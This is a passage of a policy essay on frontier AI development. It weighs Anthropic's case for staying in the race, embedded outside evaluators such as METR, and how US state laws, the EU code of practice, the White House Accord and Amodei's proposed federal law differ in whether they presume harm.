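Another reader defended staying in the race with an example in which things would go well with 80% probability if Anthropic built very advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor did. If Anthropic would otherwise have won, dropping out would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%. The arithmetic is right, but any company that thinks it is the most careful can make the same argument. If three companies make it, at least two are wrong about being the most careful, and all three keep racing. Anthropic's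 participation might also push its competitors to hurry, which would lower both percentages.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thinks Anthropic's example encourages other companies to adopt better practices but also to race towards superintelligence, and that the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's practices are inadequate.

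The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a harsher statement that appeared on 18 November, before the delay became public. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", objecting that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. The accusation of inconsistency is fair, even with the six-week delay. But the people who signed ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, so it is hard to tell from their agreement that Anthropic is unsafe what they think it should do instead.

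Lifland's alternative is to pause research on AI capabilities as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei expects careful development to achieve much more, so they disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

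Companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint slowdown might look like one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even an unfounded fear of breaking the law may discourage companies from cooperating on safety. It recommends that the government issue guidance or create legal exemptions. Amodei also thinks some kinds of coordination would need government support.

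### Evaluators inside the company

Companies are less likely to trust each other's promises if nobody can check them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, can examine training and internal use as well as finished models. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given this access to six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

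Such evaluators could answer the LessWrong reader's question about whether the training delay was real. They could also make it easier for companies to slow down together, since each would have less reason to fear that another was secretly pulling ahead.

Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf rejects the comparison in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) because banks admit supervisors only when the government requires it. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also expects pay to undermine evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who earn much less may hope to work there. Matching that pay would probably require money from people invested in the company's success.

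Karpf is right that giving evaluators access does not give them authority. An embedded evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but the developer still decides whether to release the model and may redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's October study. Even so, evaluators who can publish their conclusions are much better than none, especially if several organisations with different funders do the work.

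Karpf also claims that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself and supports only rules that favour Anthropic. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's other proposals, since he had already asked in June for mandatory testing, going beyond President Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The second is more plausible, because rules that resemble Anthropic's existing practices would be easier for Anthropic to follow than for its competitors.

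### Which rules presume harm?

A developer that can't show its model is safe has to keep it restricted under a precautionary rule, but can release it under a disclosure rule as long as it publishes the required information.

The American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires them to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

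Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits should make it harder for a company to misrepresent its practices. But they don't require an examination of each model before release, and a company might release several models between audits.

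Disclosure can still influence what companies do. A developer that has to publish its framework may be embarrassed to publish a weak one, and competitors, journalists and courts can compare its promises with its actions. But the developer chooses how much risk to accept. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company supported several of these state laws but no longer considers transparency sufficient.

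The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to presuming harm. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who accept its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks from their most capable models are acceptable, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks are within those limits. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also sets the limits and makes the first judgment, so the standard of proof could be low.

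The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

Gan's model suggests why the missing speed limit could matter. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the companies would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, because racing would have become less dangerous. The model exaggerates this response somewhat, since its companies gain nothing from using computing power to serve customers.

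| Rule | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Disclosure |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Disclosure |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | From the start of 2027 | Disclosure, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Safety controls and audits, without penalties |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | The developer must judge the risk acceptable before going ahead |
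| Amodei's proposed law | Proposal | Testing and a waiting period, with a government power to block models |

The federal law that Amodei proposed in November would go furthest. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. An earlier Anthropic framework would also require developers to show how they had reduced catastrophic risks and to answer to an agency with the power to act.

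Whether such a law presumed harm would depend on who had the burden of proof. If an agency had to prove that a model was too dangerous before blocking it, the agency would usually know less about the model than the developer did. If developers first had to show that they had controlled the risks, the law would presume harm for every company it covered. A careful developer would then have less reason to fear that caution would make it fall behind competitors under the same law.

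Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability alone would be a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

A government that can block models could misuse that power or make bad decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.
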